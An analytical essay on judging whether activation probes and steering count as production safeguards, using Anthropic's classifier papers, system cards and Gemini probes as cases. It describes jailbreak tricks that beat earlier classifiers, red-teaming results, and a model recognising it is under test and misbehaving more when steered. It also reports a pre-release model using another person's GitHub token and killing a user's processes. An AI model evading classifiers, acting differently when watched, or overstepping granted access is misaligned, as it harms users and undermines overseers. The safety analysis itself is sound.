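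Needing little extra computation can also mislead, because reports explain it in much the same way for both kinds of tool. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation for its newer system, which includes probes, at about 1%. A phrase like "uses Claude's existing computation" would fit either that system or self-assessment.

If a news report mentions an instruction to the model, or a reason that the model writes for its verdict, the tool probably works by generating text. If it mentions a classifier trained on hidden states or activations, the tool is probably a probe. The number of tokens is weaker evidence, because a suffix probe also adds tokens to the input. If the report has none of these details, the resolver should look for the developer's own technical description.

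### A decision procedure

1. List the parts of the tool that run when the served model handles a request, or when the company checks the request afterwards. Leave out anything that the company used only in training or research. If nothing remains, the tool fails.
2. See whether any part directly changes the served model's activations. If so, that part qualifies. A change to the prompt or to the model's parameters is not enough.
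3. See whether any part takes the served model's activations as input and is separate from the layers that write the model's own text. A linear probe, a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features and a retrained branch all qualify. A model that writes a verdict on its own conversation does not.
4. If no part qualifies, the tool fails. If some do, ask whether the tool would act differently on any request without them. If it would, the tool passes, and the traffic, effect and evidence tests apply to those parts.
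5. If public sources don't say what the tool takes as input or changes, treat the mechanism as unproven and do not count the tool until a source does.

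## Deciding whose requests the tool runs on

The traffic test requires the tool to run on requests that come from outside the developer and are sent for some purpose other than testing. A tool that passes the mechanism test fails this one if it has run only on prompts the developer's researchers wrote.

Whether a request counts as production use depends only on the sender's purpose. Companies often test changes on their customers, as in canary releases and A/B tests, but those requests still count because the customers send them for their own purposes, such as getting a recipe.

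| Source of requests | Why the sender sends them | Traffic test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | To measure the model | Fails |
| Internal red-teamers | To find weaknesses | Fails |
| Paid outside red-teamers | To find weaknesses, for pay | Fails |
| Stored user conversations | To try out a tool or model on realistic text | Fails |
| The developer's staff and agents | To get real work done for the developer | Fails, but deserves its own question |
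| Invited customers | To get their own work done, or to try the product | Passes if the work is real |
| The general public | For their own purposes | Passes |

### Benchmarks and red-teamers

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. It can show how well a probe works on those prompts, but no user is waiting for a reply.

Requests from red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does, don't count as production traffic because they are tests. Requests from internal red-teamers also fail because they come from staff. Paid outside red-teamers are third parties, so a criterion that required only "requests from outside the company" would include them by accident. The red-teaming results for Claude's classifiers, covered in the next section, are evidence of how hard the classifiers are to evade, not of whose traffic they screen.

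A probe that runs only on requests from people paid to produce data for the developer fails the test, even if the volume is large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges with Claude through human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 400,000 a day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the kinds of work it buys from such platforms: choosing between responses, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Because these people are paid to produce data for Anthropic, a probe that ran only on these 133 million exchanges would fail the test.

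During those eleven months Anthropic did not run its blocking classifiers for biological weapons on the platforms' traffic, although it had been deploying models with those safeguards since May 2025. A company can therefore "deploy" a safeguard without running it on a large source of requests, so a resolver should check which sources an announcement covers.

Tests by outside laboratories are also weak evidence of what runs for customers, whether or not the testers saw a tool in use. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentioned organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, whereas generally released models ship with classifiers.

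Some members of the public also try to break chatbots, for fun or out of curiosity. A resolver can't separate their requests from everyone else's and doesn't need to, since they are a small part of the traffic.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic audited it for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Researchers read and changed the activations of a model that customers later used, so the audit is a good case for the traffic test.

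One of their tools was the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer of the model.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it in English.
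3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

Nothing in these steps rewards a description for being true, or even readable. To get readable English, the team first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

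FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

During the audit, the tool helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

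The team also used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would with customers. The model's output sometimes mentions this suspicion, but the researchers wanted to find cases where it did not. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a grader check whether any of the descriptions referred to a test.

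This method found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding.

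The 5% line comes from a control in which the method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude for coding. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rule flags a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even rare errors matter. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning one, and the errors were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. On a blackmail scenario it found less than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens are a small part of a long response.

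The descriptions are often wrong in detail. According to The Decoder, they were right about general topics about 64% of the time, but about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the descriptions contained more unsupported details as training went on. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can also make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

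The awareness result is better supported because it doesn't depend on any single description. The measure was higher on tests than on real use, changed as expected under steering, and stayed level or fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Even a critical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. The percentages are best used to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise.

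### Steering in the audit

Anthropic also used steering to suppress evaluation awareness and see how the model behaved. One steering vector came from two prompts, one saying the assistant was being tested through a simulated conversation and the other saying it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers steered the model away from "testing" at every layer, with a strength equal to a tenth of the average size of an activation in the middle layer. Stronger steering produced too much garbled or odd output. For comparison, they also steered with unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

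In Anthropic's automated audits, where another AI model plays the user, the steered model mentioned testing less often than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and misbehaved more often, though still less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

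For the system card, Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The steering substantially reduced unspoken awareness but left it fairly high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later steered in both directions on six evaluations, and awareness, as measured by their autoencoder, rose or fell accordingly on all six.

Both tools pass the mechanism test, but neither passes the traffic test, because Anthropic's accounts of this work don't show either one running on live customer requests. The steered model answered simulated users and test questions, and the autoencoder processed existing transcripts.

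The later release of the model doesn't change the result. Anthropic would have little reason to give customers the steered version, since the steering made the model more willing to help with misuse. But a news report could accurately state that Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 and that customers use Claude Opus 4.6, and a reader could easily conclude that customers use the steered version.

Live use of the autoencoder is also unlikely, at least on every token, because it would take too much compute. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use it in future pre-deployment audits, so more cases like this one are likely.

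### Stored user conversations

To compare with ordinary use, the researchers ran the autoencoder on activations from random transcripts from Claude's website and API, whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in fewer than 1% of the website transcripts. One could loosely say that Anthropic ran an activation-reading tool on user traffic.

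The developer replayed real users' prompts offline, so nothing the tool did could reach those users. The developer chose to run the tool on the prompts for its own research and could have stopped at any time without a customer noticing. The prompts were still a test set, though a more realistic one than a set written by researchers.

The developer also chooses what goes into the set, which can make a tool look much better than it would be in use. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests. In a set of 10,000 stored requests, half of them attacks, it correctly flags 4,500 and wrongly flags 50, so 99% of its flags are right. On the live traffic in the earlier example, where only 100 of a million requests are attacks, fewer than 1% of its flags are right. A company might reasonably publish the first result and then decide not to deploy the probe.

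The Opus 4.6 system card has an even clearer example of real prompts becoming test data. Anthropic took conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 had behaved badly, and had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each write five new responses. The prompts came from users, but the new responses were only for evaluation. The same reasoning applies to the test sets for the Gemini probes, which the section on public evidence covers.

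A tool can pass the traffic test even if it processes requests after a delay. Suppose Larkfield runs a probe every night over all of that day's conversations and suspends the accounts the probe flags. This is passive monitoring with a delay of a few hours, and it passes because the probe is part of how Larkfield deals with those customers. A resolver should ask whether the tool continues to process new requests or runs only on a batch someone selected for study.

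### Invited customers and trials before release

Requests made before a model's public release can count as user traffic. In the week of 26 January 2026, Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with the unreleased Opus 4.6 on live conversations, and later analysed those that users had rated or classifiers had flagged. These requests count as user traffic because users made them for their own reasons, even though Anthropic was testing the model. The analysis wouldn't count as a probe deployment, however, because other Claude models judged the conversations.

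Anthropic also gave a small set of customers early versions of Opus 4.6, mostly to test its capabilities and usability. Their requests are harder to classify. A customer who runs sample problems and sends back comments is evaluating the model, while one who connects it to a real help desk for a month is using it, regardless of how the arrangement is labeled in the contract. A resolver who can't tell whether the requests were mostly evaluation or actual use should not count them.

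Limiting a model to invited users also affects how to calculate a tool's share of traffic. In May 2026, The Decoder described Claude Mythos Preview as available only to selected partners. A probe on every request to such a model would cover 100% of that model's user traffic but perhaps a very small part of the company's. A question about "at least 10% of user traffic" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the model's traffic or the company's.

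### The developer's own staff and agents

Internal deployment is the exclusion most open to dispute, because staff and their agents do real work. Anthropic's staff widely used several unfinished versions of Opus 4.6 for ordinary software engineering. In one case, the model logged in to GitHub with an access token it had identified as someone else's. In another, it shut down all of a user's processes on a system because one appeared to be broken. A monitor that caught such actions would be useful in practice.

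Monitoring has also grown. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 on about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in staff's coding sessions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers automatic offline monitoring of such sessions. By August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents.

A rule that counts only outside users will also miss some models permanently. The August risk report describes an internal "Model 2", which Anthropic has no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, describes the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". If developers keep their most capable models internal, the most important activation monitors may never run on customer requests.

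There are also good reasons to exclude internal use. After a false alarm, an employee loses a few minutes and has to explain it to a colleague, whereas a customer may lose an answer they paid for and go to a competitor. A company can therefore run a much less accurate probe on its staff than on the public, and success with one group is weak evidence that a probe is ready for the other. An internal probe may also be designed to detect the model's own misbehaviour rather than misuse.

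Internal use is also hard to separate from testing. Anthropic describes its early versions as deployed for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and one employee may do both in the same afternoon. The amount of internal traffic is also easy to change. If Larkfield's 400 employees each send 50 requests a day, they send 20,000. One team running a batch of agents overnight could add 200,000, and a probe on that batch alone would then cover about 91% of internal requests.

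On balance, a question about "production deployment" should exclude internal use by default, mainly because it is hard for outsiders to check. A question writer who cares about the risk from a developer's own agents should ask about internal deployment separately. If one question covered both, a minor internal trial could settle it, even though most forecasters had read it as being about customers.

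The monitor in the Opus 4.6 system card fails the mechanism test regardless of this choice, because it uses a second Claude model to judge what the first one does. The phrase "offline monitoring" doesn't establish the mechanism, since it could describe a tool that reads either text or activations.

### How much traffic, and for how long

Even when the requests come from the public, most people wouldn't call the tool deployed if it ran on too few of them or for too short a time. The table applies two minimums to trials that Larkfield might run on a service with a million customer requests a day. In the final column, the tool must run on at least 10% of requests on each of 30 consecutive days.

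| Larkfield's probe runs on | Requests covered | No minimum | 10% only | 30 days only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests for 45 days | 450,000 | Counts | Excluded | Counts | Excluded |
| All requests for one day | 1 million | Counts | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| Half of requests for 14 days | 7 million | Counts | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| 10% of requests for 30 days | 3 million | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
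| All requests for 60 days, then withdrawn | 60 million | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The rule requires both a minimum share of requests and a minimum period because the share alone would exclude the 1% canary but admit the one-day trial, and the period alone would do the reverse. Requiring both excludes a 14-day A/B test that covers more than twice as many requests as the smallest trial that passes. Some forecasters will dislike that result, but the rule is meant to find tools that a company has kept, and two weeks is a normal length for an experiment.

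Both numbers are a matter of judgement. A writer looking for the first serious use of a tool might choose 1% and 7 days, while one asking whether probes have become a standard part of a service might choose 50% and 90 days.

A minimum share of requests also favours small companies. A 1% canary at Larkfield covers 10,000 requests a day and fails, while a start-up with 500 requests a day can pass by running a probe on 50 of them. An absolute minimum, such as 10,000 requests a day, would fix this, but companies seldom publish their request counts. Naming the companies that the question covers is simpler.

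The 10% minimum should apply to each day, as it does in the table. If it applied to the average over 30 days, a company could run a probe on all requests for three days, turn it off for the other 27, and still reach 10%. Brief outages shouldn't restart the count, and neither should replacing the probe with a retrained version that passes the mechanism test.

The question also has to define the total from which the share is calculated. Requests are a better unit than customers because counting requests measures how much of the service's work the tool takes part in. For example, if a probe checks a random 10% of requests, a customer who sends 50 requests has a 99.5% chance of having at least one checked, so the probe covers nearly all frequent customers but only 10% of requests. A sensible default total is all user requests to one named product or model, since a company may add a probe only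 where it sees a particular risk. If the question doesn't name the product or model, a company could pass by choosing the smallest one it sells.

If Larkfield deploys a tool and later withdraws it, whether the tool counts depends on the tense of the question. Suppose the probe covers all requests from 1 March to 29 April. It counts for a question about whether Larkfield "will have deployed" a probe by 30 November, but not for one about whether a probe "will be in production use" on that date. The first wording suits a forecaster who wants to know whether the technology can work at scale, and the second suits one who wants to know whether companies find it worth keeping.

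A 30-day rule also makes the real deadline earlier. If a question closes on 30 November, the probe must reach 10% of requests by 1 November. A company that starts with a 1% canary in mid-October and raises the share gradually may miss that date, even if the probe covers every customer by the time the question closes. The question writer can avoid this by requiring only that the 30 days begin before the deadline and letting the resolver wait until they end.

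Exact shares of requests are rarely public, so the resolver will often rely on descriptions. "All traffic" clearly meets a 10% minimum, and so, reasonably, does "a large portion", the phrase reported for Claude's self-assessment. "Some users" or "a limited rollout" isn't enough unless another source gives a figure that meets the minimum.

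## Deciding whether the output changes anything: the probes on Claude

The effect test excludes a probe if nobody acts on its scores, but it can be hard to judge whether anyone does, as with Anthropic's probes on Claude. One ran on Claude's traffic in December 2025, apparently without stopping any response. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing a probe that helped decide which customers' requests to block.

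### What can follow a flag

| What follows a flag | What changes | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| The system logs it | Nothing outside the tool's records | Fails |
| Someone reviews it later | A person or a program examines a conversation that has already taken place | Passes if the review can lead to action |
| The system escalates it to another classifier | A second classifier examines the exchange | Depends on what the second verdict leads to |
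| The company acts against the account | The user gets a warning, a restriction or a ban | Passes |
| The system blocks the response | The user gets a refusal, a response cut short or another model's answer | Passes |

Whether escalation changes anything depends on what the second classifier can do. If it can stop a response, the probe contributes to that effect by sending it the exchange. If the classifier only writes to a log, escalation uses some computation but changes nothing for anyone.

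The change has to concern the request, conversation or account that the tool flagged. Indirect effects don't count, because almost any measurement would then qualify. For example, Larkfield's managers might look at a month of stored scores and decide to build a new safeguard, which would eventually affect customers, but a survey or a benchmark could prompt the same decision.

The effect test does not require a probe to change the output for any minimum share of requests, because attacks are rare and a good misuse probe leaves nearly every response unchanged. The 10% minimum applies to the requests the probe runs on.

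### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were language models trained on synthetic examples. Anthropic generated the examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that, for instance, allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

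Those classifiers judged the prompt and the response separately, and attackers exploited the gap. Some scattered a harmful question through a piece of computer code and told Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the response looked innocent by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. It cost half as much again to run, so they put a smaller text classifier in front of it to screen the traffic. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening:

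1. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the exchange proceeds, and the system smooths its scores over recent tokens.
2. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, each taken before the sigmoid: z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.
4. If z_final passes a second threshold, the system flags the exchange. In live use, a flag stops the response.

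Suppose the second threshold is 0. If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −1, the total is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system flags an exchange that the text classifier alone would have cleared. If the text classifier gives −3, the total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the exchange passes despite the probe's positive score. The probe therefore also has a large influence on the verdict, though its share isn't exactly 55%, since that depends on how widely each component's scores vary. Removing the probe would change some decisions, so the system passes the mechanism test.

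Training the probe was less simple than its formula. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the exchange token by token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position t by its smoothed score z̄:

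w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_t′)

If the scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 5% and 95%. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which suits a system where one flag cuts off everything that follows. For smoothing, a 16-token average worked best in training.

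The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At that setting, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

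Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than either alone, because the two tended to miss different attacks. Pairing two text classifiers helped less. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure success, which probably overstates the gain a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### The red-teaming results

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

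| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

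The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one serious attack took about 30 hours to develop, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the cascade without it, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme broke the cascade of text classifiers on all eight questions, which nobody in the programme had managed, and the same could happen to the newer system.

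The classifiers refused requests during red-teaming, and the researchers used each participant's refusal rate to decide whose attempts to count. But requests from paid red-teamers fail the traffic test. The same requests have to pass both that test and the test of whether the output changes anything, so a resolver can't combine these refusals with a run on customers' traffic that may have blocked nothing.

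### Whether the December run blocked anything

The published statements about customers' traffic don't agree.

| Source | Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, main text | "shadow deployment on production traffic", from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | The system blocked nothing |
| The same paragraph | The 0.05% flag rate is "the proportion of queries refused" | The system blocked responses |
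| The paragraph before it | The system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5" | The system blocked responses |
| A figure caption in the appendix | Refusal rates from "the first week after deployment to production traffic" | The system blocked responses |
| Anthropic's post | "one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic" | Either |

"Shadow deployment" is the most specific of these terms, and the paper gives dates for it. The introduction also uses the term when first reporting the 0.05% rate. "Refused" may be shorthand for what the system would have refused if it had been live.

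The word "guard" is weak evidence, because the paper also uses it for test setups. In a passage about a red-teaming experiment, Cunningham and colleagues say they used their earlier cascade "to guard Claude Opus 4". The sentence about Sonnet 4.5 may only identify the model whose activations the probe reads.

The caption is harder to explain away. It gives a week, while the main text gives a month, and it covers all four systems, some of which may have been live. "Deployment to production traffic" could still include a shadow run. The system probably blocked nothing in December, but a resolver shouldn't treat this as settled. Cunningham and colleagues don't say when blocking began.

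For every million queries, the reported rates give these figures:

- The probe scores all 1,000,000 and clears 945,000 by itself.
- The text classifier reads the other 55,000, and the combined score clears 54,500 of them.
- The system flags 500.
- If the system is live, it stops 500 responses. If the run is purely a shadow deployment, it stops none.

The 55,000 escalations don't show that the probe's output changed anything, because in a shadow run they lead only to another recorded score. The traffic test is easier to meet. The run lasted 32 days, counting the first and last, and Anthropic describes the probe as screening all traffic, although the paper doesn't give the share of Sonnet 4.5's traffic that the run covered. For a question closing at the end of January 2026, a careful resolver would still answer No, because the probe's effect is unproven.

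Blocking would turn the 500 flags per million queries into refusals. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries compared with the original classifiers, which refused 0.38%. Compared with the paper's own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe would refuse 360 queries per million, so adding the probe saves a great deal of computation but refuses 140 more.

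Cunningham and colleagues described an earlier version of the work in an abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. There they called a cascade of classifiers without probes "production-grade" and mentioned probes only as something they explored at the end. The abstract in the conference proceedings includes probes in the production-grade system. Readers can tell which version a source describes by the refusal rate, which is 0.036% for the cascade without a probe and 0.05% for the one with a probe. In both versions, "production-grade" describes a standard of quality and doesn't establish that the system was in use.

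### The six cyber probes on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic announced another set of probes in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The model was good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic's six probes for cybersecurity misuse measure the model's activations while it writes a response, so they pass the mechanism test.

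News reports differ on what a flag could lead to. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the new controls "may include" real-time tools that could block traffic. Cyber Security News also uses "may include". A day after Axios, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement "including the ability to block traffic identified as malicious". A company can have that ability without using it, so Fortune's wording doesn't establish that blocking had begun, though a reader could reasonably conclude that it had.

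Anthropic also warned, in a passage quoted by Axios, that the measures "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Passive monitoring creates little friction for honest users unless reviewers act on false alarms, so Anthropic probably expected to block some requests, though the warning doesn't establish when it would do so.

At launch, the probes appear to have been used for passive monitoring. Axios describes controls meant to identify and respond to people who abuse the model, which implies that someone or something acted on the flags, but it doesn't establish how many flags led to a review or a suspended account. A question that counted passive monitoring could reasonably have resolved Yes on these reports, though a strict resolver might have wanted a clearer statement that flags led to action. A question that required blocking should have stayed open.

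### Blocking on later models

Anthropic introduced blocking with Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the model's safeguards automatically detect and block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk uses. Anthropic was testing the safeguards on this less capable model before releasing its strongest models more widely, but the requests came from customers and so still count as user traffic. The article shows that requests are blocked, but the safeguards it describes could be text classifiers rather than activation probes.

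Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June 2026, describes a probe on Claude's internal activations that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and escalates what it flags to a separate language model. That model decides "in combination with the initial probe's verdict" whether to block the conversation. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 on most interfaces. A user who gets Opus 4.8's answer hasn't been refused, but the probe has helped change which model replied, and rerouting counts as blocking.

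The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published on 24 July, describes the same two stages. Opus 5 follows Fable 5's rules, except that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards would block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, with the same exception. That statement doesn't cover how the safeguards work, but it would be surprising if Anthropic had dropped the probe without changing the policy. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 is weaker, because Anthropic compares that model's safeguards to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

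These cards don't establish that the blocking probe is one of the six from February. Anthropic trained the newer cyber classifiers on examples of misuse and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, and the probe may be new. That would matter for a question about "the six probes announced with Opus 4.6", but not for one about "an activation probe on Claude".

The other gap is that the Fable 5 card's passage on classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests on all recent frontier models doesn't identify their mechanism. The passage does say that the cyber system is modelled on Constitutional Classifiers. The clearest public statement that a probe helps block Claude's responses is therefore about hacking rather than weapons, the subject of the January paper.

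On a reasonable reading, the probe on Fable 5 also meets the default minimum period, because the Opus 5 card appeared 45 days after the Fable 5 card and still treats Fable 5's cyber classifier as current. Thirty days from 9 June ended on 8 July, so a question about Claude that used all four tests could have resolved Yes by late July.

### How many users notice

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback to another model, so fewer than 5% involve one. That upper limit is far higher than the 0.05% in the January paper, but the two figures measure different things. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and the development of advanced AI, so the cyber probe causes only some of the fallbacks.

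A session also contains many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the system independently flagged 0.25% of them, about 4.9% of sessions would include a flag. Real flags probably cluster, since someone who asks one suspicious question often asks another, so the true share of requests flagged could be higher or lower than 0.25%.

Interconnects adds that the main safety filters tell users when they trigger, and that examples were already spreading online. Such posts are decent evidence of the effect, but they can't show whether a probe was involved, because users would see the same message if the filter were a text classifier.

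A block can also come late. In one test, Anthropic had its model try to exploit flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A response that a probe stops partway still counts as blocked, even if the user has seen some of the work.

Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 for trusted partners, and approved security professionals can have the blocks on Opus 5 removed. A question that requires blocking should therefore count only requests that could be blocked if flagged. This probably makes little difference to whether Fable 5 and Opus 5 meet a 10% minimum, because the block is on by default for both.

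### Whether shadow deployment should count

There is a good case for counting a shadow deployment as a production deployment. Engineers call it a deployment, and it runs the probe inside a serving engine on live requests, which research tools handle badly. It also measures false alarms on real traffic, which no benchmark can do properly. Once the probe is running, blocking may need only a change of settings, so a definition that excludes shadow deployment could depend on a setting that outsiders can't see.

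But a company running a shadow deployment has not yet accepted the consequences of wrongly blocking users, and it may decide not to. At the January paper's flag rate, a live system would stop 500 responses per million queries, many of them to innocent questions. If blocking really takes only a change of settings, a company that hasn't made the change probably has a reason. If shadow runs counted, a question about production use would resolve Yes for tools that companies tried and rejected.

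A shadow run also leaves part of the safeguard untested. Attackers get no refusals, so they have no reason to look for ways around the probe, and the run doesn't use the software that stops a response. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, so a probe with excellent scores may still fail when the company starts to rely on it.

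The definition of production deployment should exclude shadow deployment by default. Most people who ask whether a safeguard is in production want to know whether it protects anyone, and in a shadow run it doesn't. A forecaster interested in engineering progress can ask instead whether a company "will have run an activation probe on live user traffic", which a shadow run would satisfy. That question is worth asking because such a run is probably the best public sign that blocking may follow.

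### Whether passive monitoring should count

Passive monitoring is a harder case because its effect can depend on the kind of misuse. The user gets the full response, so the flag comes too late if one answer is enough to do serious damage, which is mainly a concern with weapons. But a hacking campaign may need hundreds of requests, and a company that bans the account after the first twenty can prevent most of the harm.

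False alarms also do less damage because a reviewer can dismiss a mistaken flag before the customer learns of it, so the company can set a lower threshold. Claude's self-assessment is not a probe, but it shows how much a company may rely on this kind of monitoring.

The main objection is that a company may review few of the requests its probe flags. Suppose a probe flags 500 of Larkfield's million daily requests, and the company's reviewers have time to read 50. Nobody sees the other 450, so for those the probe has no more effect than it would in shadow mode. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company reads every flag or only a few when it has time.

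The Opus 5 system card mentions "monitoring linear probes", which suggests that Anthropic uses probes to watch traffic as well as to block it. In the passage, however, Anthropic sampled traffic from these probes and had a language model grade it, using a privacy-preserving method, to compare how often different models blocked certain requests. This use fails the effect test because it is a study. The word "monitoring" makes it likely that the probes' flags also feed into enforcement, but it doesn't prove it.

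Passive monitoring should count by default when a public source shows that flags regularly go to a person or system that can act on the account or the conversation. The source doesn't need to give the number of flags reviewed, since companies rarely publish it. A statement that the company "monitors" traffic with probes isn't enough, because the company could be using the flags only for statistics. A question writer who cares about weapons should require blocking instead, because a single answer may be enough to cause harm.

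## Deciding whether the public evidence is enough: the Gemini probes and vendor claims

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 links a probe to a named model, all of that model's traffic, and blocked conversations. Most public claims about probes leave out at least one of these details. Google DeepMind's January 2026 paper on Gemini includes a short claim of deployment, but nearly all its detail is about experiments. A forecaster who reads it quickly may mistake the test results for evidence about what runs for users.

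### What Google DeepMind tested

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to spot prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, so the study doesn't cover stopping a response partway through. Cyber misuse is hard for any classifier to detect because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's, or like ordinary programming.

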